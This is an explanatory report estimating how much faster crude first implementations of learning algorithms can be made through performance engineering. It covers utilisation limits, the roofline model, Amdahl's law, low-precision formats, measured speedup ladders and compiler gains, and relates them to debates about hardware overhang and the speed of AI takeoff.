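# How much faster a crude new learning algorithm can be made by engineering

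## What the question asks

A learning algorithm is a procedure by which a computer gets better at a task from examples or trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for that task. New learning algorithms usually begin as research code, written to test an idea. The code works but is slow, and may take a week to do a job that the same machine could finish in an hour. Performance engineering makes the program faster without changing what the algorithm computes. Engineers rewrite the program in a faster language, rearrange its work to suit the processor, or eventually design a new processor for it.

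The size of the gap matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI. Suppose a crude program with modest abilities costs a thousand times more to run than it needs to. By removing the waste, its makers could run it much faster, or run a thousand copies for the price of one, without any new ideas about intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether such a change could turn an unimpressive system into a dangerous one with little warning.

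### Why first versions are slow

People who write a first version want to know whether the idea works at all, so they only need it to run fast enough to get an answer before their patience or money runs out. They therefore combine routines from existing libraries in a language such as Python, which is quick to write but slow to run. Those routines are written for general use. When run one after another, they repeatedly check their inputs, copy data unnecessarily, and write results to memory only for the next routine to read them back.

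Researchers also change the program daily, and finely tuned code is hard to change, so slow, readable code is the sensible choice while they are still developing the method. An engineer might spend three weeks making one step run ten times faster, and the researcher might then drop that step.

Whether faster code is worth the engineering time depends on how much is spent running it. Halving the running cost of an experiment that uses $1,000 of computing saves $500, which pays for a few hours of an engineer's time. Halving a bill of $100 million saves $50 million, which pays for a large team. A small group with a cheap experiment therefore has good reason to leave its code slow, but a company spending heavily on an algorithm does not. As a result, implementations of the same published method can range from very wasteful to close to the limits of the machine.

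### How to measure the gain

Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) that each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about two billion FLOP, because each of the million entries in the answer needs about a thousand multiplications and a thousand additions. Most of the work in present-day neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind systems such as chatbots, is matrix multiplication.

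Chip makers state a peak rate for each processor. On a chip with a peak of 100 trillion FLOP per second, that multiplication would ideally take 20 millionths of a second. If a program takes two thousandths of a second to do it, the program's utilisation, the share of the chip's capacity it uses, is 1 per cent. Engineering can then make the program at most 100 times faster, unless the engineer finds operations it could skip or moves it to other hardware.

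On graphics processors, which were built for video games and now do most of the computing in AI, programmers divide the work into kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, across the chip's many arithmetic units. A much faster kernel does not make the whole program as much faster. If a fraction *p* of the running time goes into one kernel, and an engineer makes that kernel *s* times faster, the program as a whole becomes

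1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. With nine-tenths of the time in the kernel and a hundredfold improvement to it, the program gains a factor of about 9. Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl.

A speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, for the same result. Most of the confusion about speedups comes from the choice of old program, called the baseline. If a finished program takes one second, it is correct to report a speedup of 500 over a Python prototype that took 500 seconds, or of 4 over a competent version in a compiled language that took four seconds. The machines matter as much as the code. A speedup of 200 from moving to a graphics processor is far less impressive if the old program used only one of its machine's 64 cores. A team that spreads a job over a hundred machines may also get its answer a hundred times sooner without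 saving any money.

A learning system has running costs at two stages. During training, the algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to fit its examples. During inference, the trained system performs a task, such as answering a question or steering a robot. Cheaper training lets researchers try more experiments or build a larger system for the same money, and cheaper inference lets people run more copies of a system they already have. An engineer can reduce the cost of one stage without changing the cost of the other.

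### Five ways in which AI gets cheaper

AI systems get cheaper, or more capable for the same effort, for several reasons at once, and published figures often mix them.

| What changes | Example | Implementation overhang? |
|---|---|---|
| Better code | A team rewrites its training program in a compiled language and gets the same numbers in a tenth of the time | Yes |
| A better algorithm | A new network design reaches the same accuracy with half the operations | No |
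| Better data | Researchers remove duplicates and junk from the training text, and the system reaches the same score from fewer examples | No |
| Better chips | The unchanged program runs on next year's processor | No |
| More money | A company rents ten times as many processors | No |

The table includes more money because a bigger budget, like a lower cost per result, produces a better system sooner, and the two are easy to confuse from outside. Strictly speaking, more money does not lower the cost of any given result.

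In this report, implementation overhang means how many times faster a working algorithm would run if engineers fitted its code well to existing hardware without changing its results. The term is not standard. Differences of rounding don't count as changes, since adding the same numbers in a different order can alter the last digits. Some common tricks are borderline. Storing numbers with fewer digits makes a program faster but changes its answers slightly, so it counts as better code only if the difference never shows in the system's performance.

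A custom chip is a processor designed for one algorithm or a narrow family of them. It makes sense to count the gain from such a chip as a later and slower stage of implementation overhang, even though the chip is new hardware in the ordinary sense. Its designer is fitting a fixed algorithm to the machinery, as the programmer did, and can do it with manufacturing methods that existed when the algorithm first worked. It also makes sense to leave out the general improvement of chips from year to year, which would have come anyway.

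Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might speed up its own development, divides AI progress into software, chip technology and chip production. Software includes training algorithms, enhancements added after training and ways of using more computing while a system runs. That split suits a study of feedback loops but is too coarse for a question about code, because a better learning method and a better-written kernel would both count as software.

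### Spare hardware and takeoff

Hardware overhang is computing power that already exists beyond what an AI system needs when it first works. It depends on the world's supply of hardware, whereas implementation overhang is a property of the program itself. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an essay on how much computing artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person) would need, sets out the usual worry that once the algorithms exist, people could run them almost at once on chips and data centres all over the world. The stock of chips grows every year, so on this view an early invention is safer than a late one because less hardware would be available to run it. The essay's author thinks this argument carries little weight.

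The two overhangs multiply. If the available machines could run *K* copies of the program as first written, and engineers then cut the computation each copy needs by a factor of *H*, the same machines could run *K* × *H* copies. For example, if the machines could run ten copies at first, a hundredfold reduction would let them run a thousand.

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability, or less, to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject a chapter in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014) summarises the argument. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom models the pace with a simple ratio:

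rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people, and later the AI itself, put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might be low for hardware, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude simply by buying more of it. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Recalcitrance would also be low for badly written code, since engineers already know how to improve it. Spare resources of this sort, called overhangs, had been part of the debate for some time. The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* lists large overhangs among the conditions that, according to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, would make a sudden takeoff more likely than a gradual one.

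### A factor of a million

An early attempt to estimate the combined effect appeared in the comments under Grace's summary. Grace was then a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book for MIRI on the discussion forum LessWrong. The group's sixth meeting, in October 2014, covered the speed of takeoff.

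One commenter there considered an AI system that only just fits on the computer it runs on. Its developers would have strong reasons to make it run faster and on less hardware, and would probably succeed, because "additional efficiencies can always be wrung out of prototype software systems". The commenter thought they would likely gain a factor of 1,000 in perhaps two years. They could also add machines. If the first system ran on $100 million of hardware, a large government able to find $100 billion could supply 1,000 times as much. The two factors multiply to a million in two years or less, and the commenter stressed that the AI would not have to improve itself at any point.

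Of that factor of a million, 1,000 comes from buying more hardware, and only the other factor of 1,000 is implementation overhang. The commenter thought buying 1,000 times as much hardware was feasible for any system whose first hardware cost less than $1 billion, though near that limit the purchase would cost almost $1 trillion. The commenter also granted that the estimate treats the copies as working independently and in parallel. A million separate copies of a mediocre system are not equivalent to one system a million times better, and the estimate doesn't show how to get from the copies to the better system.

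When another participant asked where the figures came from, the commenter answered from experience. Developers, the commenter said, first get something working with whatever library code is available, and work on speed once they have proved the concept. Merging a database's tables had made queries that never finished run in a few seconds. Noticing that a matrix was mostly zeros and switching to an algorithm made for such matrices had brought a similar gain, as had writing a short script to run a program on 1,000 files.

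These examples do not support the number well. The sparse matrix example used a better algorithm, which the programmer chose after noticing something about the data. The script saved a person from starting a program 1,000 times but did not make the program itself run faster. Only the database example comes close to being relevant, and it gives no exact factor because the commenter stopped the slow queries before they finished and so had no original time to compare with the few seconds. The commenter claimed little more than this, calling the gain from any particular project a random variable and offering "no guarantees".

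A further reply pointed out a problem with any such figure. For every system that has no hardware to spare, there is another that is 1,000 times less efficient and also has none to spare. How much engineers can save therefore depends on how inefficient the first version was. This is the baseline problem again, because a figure of "1,000 times" reflects the prototype as much as the engineers' work.

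Another participant in the thread was more sympathetic, arguing that a first program very likely leaves room for a large speedup. Programmers keep it as close as possible to the abstract idea so that they can check every faster version against it. The same participant also gave a reason to doubt the two years, which was that software takes years to make full use of a new kind of processor. The example was the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3, which game developers had by one account spent eight years learning to exploit.

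The other challenge to the estimate was more fundamental. A participant asked why developers would not have done much of this work before the system reached human level, and whether the commenter was "assuming there was a sharp jump", with the previous system much worse. A team that approaches human ability in small steps will want more speed at every step, and will use up the easy gains on the way. A comment elsewhere in the discussion applied the same reasoning to hardware. If computing is cheap and helpful, and can partly replace good software, it would be surprising if a project close to human-level AI were not already using a lot of it.

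One defender of a fast takeoff suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it does nothing useful until the day it works, so nobody would have had a reason to tune it. The same participant recognized that the overhang cannot explain why the algorithm would suddenly start working. Another suggestion was that a human-level system could earn or steal the money for more hardware. That would make little difference to a project with a government's budget, though it would help a few people working in a basement a great deal.

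The software gain in the million-times estimate might not appear, its author conceded, if the last step to general intelligence consisted of joining six systems that specialists had spent years improving, with a little new code to link them. Most of the program would then already be fast. At the opposite extreme, a small team runs a new method on borrowed library code that no one has had a reason to tune.

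Measurements can largely explain where a figure like 1,000 comes from. Programmers have been speeding up slow scientific and machine-learning code for decades and have published many of the results, with both good and bad baselines. Explaining why nobody would have done the work sooner requires knowing how much people were spending on an algorithm before it became impressive, and how long the engineering took once they had a reason to start.

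## How far a first implementation runs below the machine's limit

On any given chip there is an upper limit to what better code can gain, and anyone who knows three numbers can calculate it:

running time = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation)

Operations are measured in FLOP, and utilisation is a number between 0 and 1. An engineer who keeps the same algorithm and chip can change only the utilisation, so the largest possible speedup is 1 divided by the current utilisation.

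A hypothetical prototype needs 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations for training and runs on one Rubin, a current data-centre graphics processor made by NVIDIA. NVIDIA gives the processor's peak as 4,000 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. At 1 per cent of that peak, the prototype does 40 trillion useful operations per second and takes 600,000 seconds, or about a week. At 100 per cent it would take an hour and 40 minutes, which is 100 times faster. Real training programs don't reach 100 per cent, but if good code reached 50 per cent, the job would take three hours and 20 minutes, 50 times faster than at 1 per cent. A program already at 40 per cent would take a little over four hours and could become at most 2.5 times faster, even at 100 per cent.

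A measure of how fully a program uses the machine should count only the operations that the algorithm needs. Training a neural network on one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts two of these, a multiplication and an addition, as the token passes through the network, and about four to work out how the parameter should change. Programs short of memory often discard intermediate results and compute them again. The standard measure, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), leaves out the repeats. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display, which can stay high while a chip waits for data, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out.

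A utilisation near 1 per cent does occur in practice. *EvoSkillRec* (2026), a study of automated design for recommendation systems, started from a program that did 58.67 million operations per training example and gave each chip 8,192 examples at a time. Those 481 billion operations would take 1.5 milliseconds at the chip's peak but took 107.5, a utilisation of 1.43 per cent, so by the formula the program could run 70 times faster. It is unlikely to get close to that, because recommendation systems spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables, which moves a lot of data and involves hardly any arithmetic.

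### The roofline model

A chip can't compute on numbers faster than its memory delivers them. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put this second limit beside the first:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak operations per second) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass between the processor and its main memory. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves. On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the memory limit is a sloping line that meets the flat line of the arithmetic peak at the ridge point, which is the peak divided by the bandwidth. Rubin's memory moves 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point in BF16 is about 208 operations per byte. Any program that does less arithmetic per byte is limited by memory bandwidth.

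Large matrix multiplications are well above the ridge. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a chapter on programming graphics processors, gives the best case for multiplying two square matrices of 16-bit numbers with *N* rows each. The multiplication takes 2*N*³ operations and moves 6*N*² bytes, which is *N*/3 operations per byte, or about 2,700 with 8,192 rows. At that size, the arithmetic would take at least 275 microseconds on Rubin and the data transfer only 21, so good code could come close to the peak.

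Adding two arrays number by number, by contrast, moves six bytes for each operation, because the chip reads two 2-byte numbers and writes one. Rubin's memory can support only 3.2 trillion such additions per second, so even a perfect program would reach just 0.08 per cent of the peak. Someone who relied on the first formula would wrongly expect that this program could be made 1,250 times faster.

The same mistake is easy to make with measured programs. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes an automated tool that improved a kernel for multiplying a large matrix by a single column of numbers on an H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. The tool cut the time from 9.52 to 1.95 milliseconds, a gain of 4.9 times. The most it could have gained was a little over 7 times, because the matrix fills 4.3 billion bytes and an H100 needs about 1.3 milliseconds just to read it. Someone who looked only at the first version's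 arithmetic utilisation would estimate a possible gain of some 2,200 times, since the arithmetic takes about four microseconds at the H100's peak.

Programmers can often raise the number of operations per byte without changing the algorithm. The figure of *N*/3 holds only if the program fetches each matrix from memory once, which simple code doesn't do. In MLC's example, a program that processes the matrices in tiles of 16 by 16 numbers does 8 operations per byte fetched, and one with tiles of 64 by 64 does 32. On Rubin the larger tiles would raise the memory limit from about 4 to 15 per cent of the peak. Merging kernels also helps. If ten simple operations in a row each read and write an array, one kernel that does all ten moves a tenth of the data. FlashAttention, a fast way to compute a central step in language models, likewise avoids writing a large intermediate table to memory.

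How far a first version falls below the machine's limit depends on how its author wrote it. Taha, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell*, timed a four-line multiplication kernel on NVIDIA's B200, which has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. The kernel ran at 5 trillion, or 0.2 per cent of the peak. They later reached 1,772 trillion on the same chip, about 350 times more. NVIDIA's *Matmul (Blackwell)*, a tutorial on the same task and chip, also starts from a kernel described as minimal. That kernel runs at 491 trillion, however, and the final version is only 3.3 times faster. To run at 491 trillion, the tutorial's first kernel must already use the chip's special matrix units, which the four-line kernel does not use.

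But few researchers would write that four-line kernel instead of calling NVIDIA's library, which reached 78 per cent of the peak in the test by Taha and colleagues. A typical AI prototype therefore has fast matrix multiplications from the start, and loses time in the steps between them.

The ridge point has also risen. Williams and colleagues compared two generations of an AMD processor that had the same memory bandwidth. The newer one could do four times as much arithmetic, which raised the ridge point from 1 operation per byte to 4.4. Programs that did less than one operation per byte gained nothing from the extra arithmetic. Rubin's ridge point is 208, so memory limits the speed of far more programs.

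### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law lowers the limit further. If engineers cannot speed up the code that takes 5 per cent of the running time, the program can become at most 20 times faster, even if the rest becomes instantaneous.

Suppose the week-long prototype spends 5 per cent of its time, about eight hours and 20 minutes, preparing data. Suppose also that this preparation cannot be sped up and that the arithmetic has to wait for it. Even at the chip's peak, the arithmetic takes another hour and 40 minutes, so the best possible run lasts about ten hours, a gain of about 17 times instead of 100. Even with the arithmetic at the peak, a gain of 50 is possible only if the preparation takes no more than 1 per cent of the original time.

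Starting a kernel is a common fixed overhead. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on software for training large models, puts it at several microseconds of the main processor's time per kernel. Rubin could multiply two matrices of 1,000 rows in half a microsecond. If each start takes five microseconds, a program of such multiplications leaves the chip idle nine-tenths of the time, however good the kernel is. Engineers can merge kernels, or record a sequence of them and start it with a single command. In the Megatron Core tests, recording parts of the sequence made training DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, 10 per cent faster. Fixed overheads slow small networks the most because these do so little arithmetic per step. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives this as the reason for the low utilisation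 of its smallest model.

By Amdahl's law, speeding up any one part of a well-tuned program gains little. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that communication between chips took 14.8 per cent of the time in a test on four chips. Running all of it at the same time as arithmetic would have made training at most 17 per cent faster. When they tried this, training became only 1 per cent faster, because the communication and the arithmetic competed for the same parts of the chip and slowed each other down.

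### Numbers with fewer digits

Storing numbers in fewer bits raises both limits, because the memory delivers more numbers per second and the chip can do more of the simpler operations at once. Rubin's peak is 130 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 4,000 trillion in 16-bit (BF16), 17,500 trillion in 8-bit and 35,000 trillion in 4-bit.

A utilisation figure therefore means little without the number format. The prototype's 40 trillion operations per second is 1 per cent of the BF16 peak, 31 per cent of the 32-bit peak and about 0.1 per cent of the 4-bit peak. If the whole job could run at the 4-bit peak, it would be 875 times faster. Researchers often measure utilisation against the BF16 peak even when they train in formats with fewer bits. Tao and colleagues do this for 8-bit runs, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does it for 4-bit runs. Measured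 this way, a 4-bit program could in principle exceed 100 per cent.

In practice the gain is far smaller, because only some of the work can use the small formats. The Megatron Core report puts the gain from 8-bit training at 10 to 25 per cent for the whole program. Sensitive steps need more digits. Reflection AI trained its language model Beam mostly in BF16 but kept a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). With the smallest formats, the program also has to store and apply extra scaling factors to restore the range of the numbers.

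Using 4-bit inputs also makes memory the bottleneck for larger multiplications. In BF16, a square multiplication reaches Rubin's ridge point, where the limit shifts from memory to arithmetic, at about 625 rows. With 4-bit inputs and 16-bit results it needs about 2,700, so many multiplications that were limited by arithmetic would now be limited by memory.

Programmers will also run out of bits to remove. Four-bit numbers can be halved in length only twice, to two bits and then to one, and each halving makes it harder to keep the system's performance unchanged.

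### Utilisation in recent training runs

Organisations that train large language models have good reason to tune their code, so their figures show roughly what serious engineering achieves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40 per cent of the machine's limit, but several recent training runs were well below that.

Beam's main training stage used 6,144 chips for three weeks. Utilisation was 21 per cent when the program was running steadily, and 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. Only 77 per cent of the elapsed time went into steps that the final model kept. The rest went to failures, restarts, lost work and other uses of the machines. The run therefore got roughly 14 per cent (0.18 × 0.77) of what the chips could have delivered. In a later stage, with texts of up to 512,000 tokens, utilisation was 7.7 per cent.

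*EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21 per cent of the machine's limit for the main stage of training another language model, with a best of 31 per cent. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish legal models, reports medians of 19 to 21 per cent on up to 400 chips. Tao and colleagues reached 34 to 40 per cent in all but one very short run. Those were their best rates in speed tests that assigned tokens at random to different parts of the model, which spreads the work evenly. One of the smaller models ran about 9 per cent slower when the test used the model's own assignments. The totals reported for the *Neurograf v1* models, which were trained on only four chips, imply an average of about 45 per cent.

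| Program | Chips | Utilisation, % of BF16 peak | Largest further gain on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoSkillRec*, starting program | 6 | 1.4 | 70 times |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, main stage | 6,144 | 21 | 4.8 times |
| *EngGPT2*, main stage | not stated | 21 | 4.8 times |
| *Mecellem Models* | up to 400 | 19–21 | 4.8–5.3 times |
| Tao and colleagues, speed tests | 16–512 | 34–40 | 2.5–2.9 times |
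| *Neurograf v1*, all models | 4 | 45 | 2.2 times |

The last column ignores memory and Amdahl's law, so the real limits are lower. If large runs can reach at most about 40 per cent utilisation, a program at 21 per cent can become only about twice as fast. A prototype at 1 per cent would become 20 to 45 times faster if it reached the utilisation of the language-model runs in the table. The 50-fold gain in the worked example is therefore optimistic for a system that needs many chips.

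Some of the missing utilisation comes from the scale and the method, and better code can recover only part of it. Chips that share a job have to exchange results and wait for one another. Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. Beam has 501 billion parameters, all of which the chips must store and update, but it uses only 23 billion of them for any one token. In the early software that Tao and colleagues set out to replace, training slowed as the total number of parameters grew, even though the arithmetic per token hardly changed.

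### Gains outside the limit

All these limits assume a fixed number of operations. A better algorithm can get the same result with fewer, and may be worth having even if it uses the chip less well. For example, a mixture of experts that needs a quarter of the operations of an ordinary network and runs at half the utilisation still trains in half the time. But poor software can cancel most of the saving. In a made-up case from Tao and colleagues, a mixture of experts needs half the arithmetic but, on poor software, runs only 1.08 times as fast.

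Peaks and ridge points differ between chips. The BF16 peak of NVIDIA's Rubin is 1.6 times that of the previous generation, Blackwell, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA doubled the width of the matrix units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so programs that need 16 bits miss much of the improvement.

Adding chips shortens the wait but does not reduce the total chip time a job needs. If 100 chips each ran the prototype's code at 1 per cent utilisation and shared the work perfectly, they would finish the week's job in about an hour and 40 minutes. One chip running at its peak would take just as long, so the 100 chips would use 100 times as much chip time.

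## Gains from rewriting code, compiling it and moving it to graphics processors

The largest well-documented speedup from code alone comes from *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture in an MIT course on performance engineering. Charles Leiserson (2018) starts with a short Python program that multiplies two matrices of 4,096 rows and speeds it up in nine steps. He runs it on a rented server that has two Intel processors with nine cores each (a core is a part of a processor that can run a program by itself) and can do at most 836 billion operations per second. Every version does the same 137 billion multiplications and additions, so the entire gain comes from doing the same arithmetic faster.

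| Version | Seconds | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Work spread over 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Matrices cut into tiles | 1.79 | 1.7 | 11,772 |
| Tiles within tiles | 1.30 | 1.4 | 16,197 |
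| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

Python is slow here because an interpreter reads, decodes and executes each statement every time that statement runs. The innermost statement of this program runs 69 billion times, taking about 300 nanoseconds each time. One core could do some 14,000 operations in that time, but the statement requires only two. Java interprets a program at first but translates the busiest parts into machine instructions while it runs. A C compiler translates the whole program beforehand.

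Reordering the loops changes only the order in which the program accesses the numbers. The processor fetches memory in blocks of 64 bytes, which hold eight numbers, and keeps recent blocks in a cache, a small, fast memory. In the first C version, the inner loop runs down a column of the second matrix. Because the matrix is stored row by row, each step moves 4,096 numbers ahead in memory and uses only one of the eight numbers fetched. Swapping two loops makes the program run along rows and use all eight. The slowest of the six possible loop orders takes 3,057 seconds, 17 times as long as the fastest.

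Dividing the outermost loop among the cores makes the program 18 times as fast. Dividing the innermost loop instead slows it to 532 seconds, almost ten times as long as a single core takes, because the program then hands out tiny pieces of work nearly 17 million times.

Tiling, which also gave large gains in the graphics processor kernels discussed earlier, lets the program reuse numbers while they are still in the cache. The simple program reads or writes memory 16.8 million times to compute one row of the answer, while computing a square block with the same number of entries takes about 528,000 reads and writes. Leiserson then repeatedly divides the matrices into quarters, so that some size of tile fits each level of cache. The first attempt continued dividing down to single numbers and took 94 seconds, about 50 times as long as the version it was meant to improve. Stopping at tiles of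 32 rows reduced the time to 1.30 seconds.

The last two steps use vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Compilers use the newest of these only when the programmer enables them, because the program might have to run on an older machine. The final version reaches 42 per cent of the machine's peak performance and is as fast as Intel's library, which takes 0.41 seconds.

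The 53,292-fold speedup is the product of gains from five kinds of change. Rewriting the Python code in C gave a factor of 18, and using all the cores gave another 18. Better use of the cache, through loop order and both kinds of tiling, gave 15. The two compiler settings gave 6, and writing the vector code by hand gave a little under 2.

### Why the example is extreme

The commonly quoted figure is slightly higher, at about 60,000. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) reported it for the same exercise, to argue that future gains in speed must come from software, algorithms and chip design now that transistors can hardly shrink further. People have since applied the figure to Python in general. UMass Amherst, announcing a tool for finding slow Python code, described Python programs as "up to 60,000 times slower" than programs in other languages.

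Most programs can't be sped up as much as matrix multiplication. Chen (2025) cautions at the end of the current version of the MIT lecture, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, that other programs have less room for improvement and start from better baselines. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts in its abstract that gains from software will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

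The main problem with the comparison is its baseline, because hardly anyone who multiplies matrices in Python writes the loops by hand. They call NumPy, a library of fast compiled routines, which takes one line. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* repeated the comparison with matrices of 1,500 rows on an old two-core laptop. Ordinary Python took 513 seconds. PyPy, an alternative version of Python that compiles frequently run code during execution, took 8.2 seconds, plain C 2.2 and NumPy 0.17. NumPy was about 3,000 times faster than the Python loops and 13 times faster than plain C. The person who ran the test called the problem one that Python is "completely unsuited for" and expected exaggerated results.

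Without the 18 cores, Leiserson's speedup comes to just under 3,000 times, and other people have found similar figures. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, an essay on speedups from the writer's own work, reports a quick test in which NumPy multiplied two matrices in about 40 milliseconds and hand-written Python loops took over two minutes, a ratio of more than 3,000. In *Amdahl's Law, Data-level Parallelism*, teaching material for a course in Shanghai, Schwertfeger and Wang (2022) report that plain C was 240 times as fast as Python on another Intel chip. Vector instructions and longer stretches of code without loop checks then raised the C program's speed from 1.3 to as much as 19.7 billion operations per second. If the two gains multiply, the total speedup is about 3,600 times.

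Spreading a program over several cores helps only if those cores were idle. A researcher who already runs 18 experiments at a time, one per core, gains nothing by spreading each experiment over all 18. For that researcher, the full series of optimizations gives at most a 3,000-fold speedup.

The speedup from each step depends heavily on the set-up. Java is 8.8 times faster than Python in Leiserson's lecture but 63 times faster in Algorithmica's *Programming Languages*, which uses matrices of 1,024 rows. C is 18 times faster than Python in Leiserson's lecture, 47 times faster in the version of the table in John Hennessy and David Patterson's Turing Award lecture, and 237 times faster in PyPy's replication. Most of this variation comes from memory and compiler settings. When a matrix is too large for the cache, a C program with its loops in the wrong order spends its time waiting for data,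 as the Python program does.

A machine-learning prototype already multiplies its matrices through a library, so it starts near the bottom of the table, and better code on the same chip could make those multiplications perhaps twice as fast. Gains of hundreds of times remain possible only where the method includes a step that no library covers and the researcher has written it as a Python loop. In an example from the same essay, a recommendation program took about a second per request because its inference method required a lot of computation, and a rewrite in C cut that to less than 10 milliseconds, a speedup of about 100 times. By Amdahl's law, such a rewrite greatly speeds up a whole prototype only if the prototype spends most of its time in its loops.

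### Plain compiled code against expert code

Scientific programmers often skip Python and write a first version in C or C++, but that version is still far slower than the machine allows. Pitr, in *Optimizing matrix multiplication*, compiled plain C loops with every relevant optimisation switched on and needed 480 seconds to multiply two matrices of 4,096 rows. A tuned library took 2.6 seconds, which is 187 times faster.

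Engineers at Intel called this distance the Ninja gap, after the few "Ninja" programmers able to close it. In 2012 they measured it for eleven small programs of the kind that do most of the computation in real applications. These programs calculated the gravitational pull among a million bodies, simulated fluid flow, modeled heat-like diffusion on a grid, reconstructed CT scans, priced financial options, filtered images and signals, drew three-dimensional volumes, sorted numbers and searched a database index. For each one, the engineers compared a straightforward version, usually written for a single core, with the best version an expert could produce.

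On a six-core Intel processor, the expert versions were on average 24 times faster than the simple ones, and at most 53 times faster. The average matches the hardware capacity that a simple program does not use, since six cores with vector instructions that process four numbers at once can do 24 operations in the time of one. On an earlier two-core processor, the average was only 7 times. The gap grew because chip makers had stopped raising clock speeds and were instead adding cores and wider vectors, which old code does not use.

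Most of the gap closed without expert work. The engineers added short directives to the plain programs, telling the compiler which loops could run on several cores and which could safely use vector instructions. That cut the average gap from 24 times to about 3 times. They then made a few well-known changes by hand, such as processing data in blocks that fit the cache, or storing values of the same kind together so that a single vector instruction could load them. These changes reduced the average gap to 1.3 times.

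They called these last changes algorithmic, but most of them count as better code, because the program does the same arithmetic on the same numbers in a different arrangement. The change to the sorting program made it do more operations, but it ran 2.3 times faster because the processor could do the new operations four at a time.

Intel had an interest in showing that ordinary programmers could get good results from its chips and compiler, and its engineers picked programs with many parts that could run at the same time. Programs whose steps depend on one another would gain less. Even so, a factor of 24 is a better guide than 53,292 to what a competent but unhurried rewrite can gain on one processor, because its baseline is code that people actually run.

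The labour required also matters. Expert tuning used to take weeks per program, whereas the directives took little effort. Luu writes in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* that the labour needed for optimisation fell drastically around November 2025, when AI agents began to do it.

### What compilers gain by themselves

Better compilers speed up existing code without any work from the programmer, but the gains come slowly. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, proposed a counterpart to Moore's law in which advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. He reasoned that switching on a compiler's optimisations makes typical programs about four times faster. If that is everything 36 years of research had achieved, compiler advances had doubled program speed twice, a gain of about 4 per cent a year, while hardware was improving by about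 60 per cent a year.

In *On Proebsting's Law*, Kevin Scott (2001) tested the claim on a standard set of benchmark programs. Optimisation made programs that work mainly with whole numbers about three times faster, and programs that work with decimal numbers about eight times faster. Over the same 36 years, those gains amount to a doubling every 23 years for the whole-number programs and every 12 years for the decimal ones. Leiserson's matrix program fits the pattern. Basic optimisation made it 3.3 times faster, and allowing the newest vector instructions raised the total to 6 times.

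Comparing optimised with unoptimised output is a rough test, since it assumes that research began with no optimisation at all. Arseny Kapoulkine (2022), a graphics programmer, instead compared two releases of one compiler, LLVM, made ten years apart. The newer release produced code that ran 10 to 20 per cent faster, but took about twice as long to compile it. At that rate, the speed of compiled code doubles in roughly 40 to 70 years.

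Compilers gain so little because they may change a program only if they can prove that the results stay the same for every possible input, and they usually can't rearrange how the program stores its data. The large steps in the ladder and in Intel's tests came from programmers giving the compiler information it could not infer, or changing the data layout themselves.

Compilers for machine learning have an easier task because neural networks consist of a fairly small number of known operations on large arrays. PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, normally runs each operation as soon as the Python program reaches it. By adding one line, a programmer can use PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, which records a stretch of the program, works out which operations follow which, and generates merged kernels that do several operations at once.

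*PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of compiling more than 180 existing models on an A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020. On average, compiling made training 1.41 times faster and inference 2.27 times faster. The baseline was ordinary PyTorch, which already ran matrix multiplications through NVIDIA's tuned routines, so the compiler could mainly improve the steps between them.

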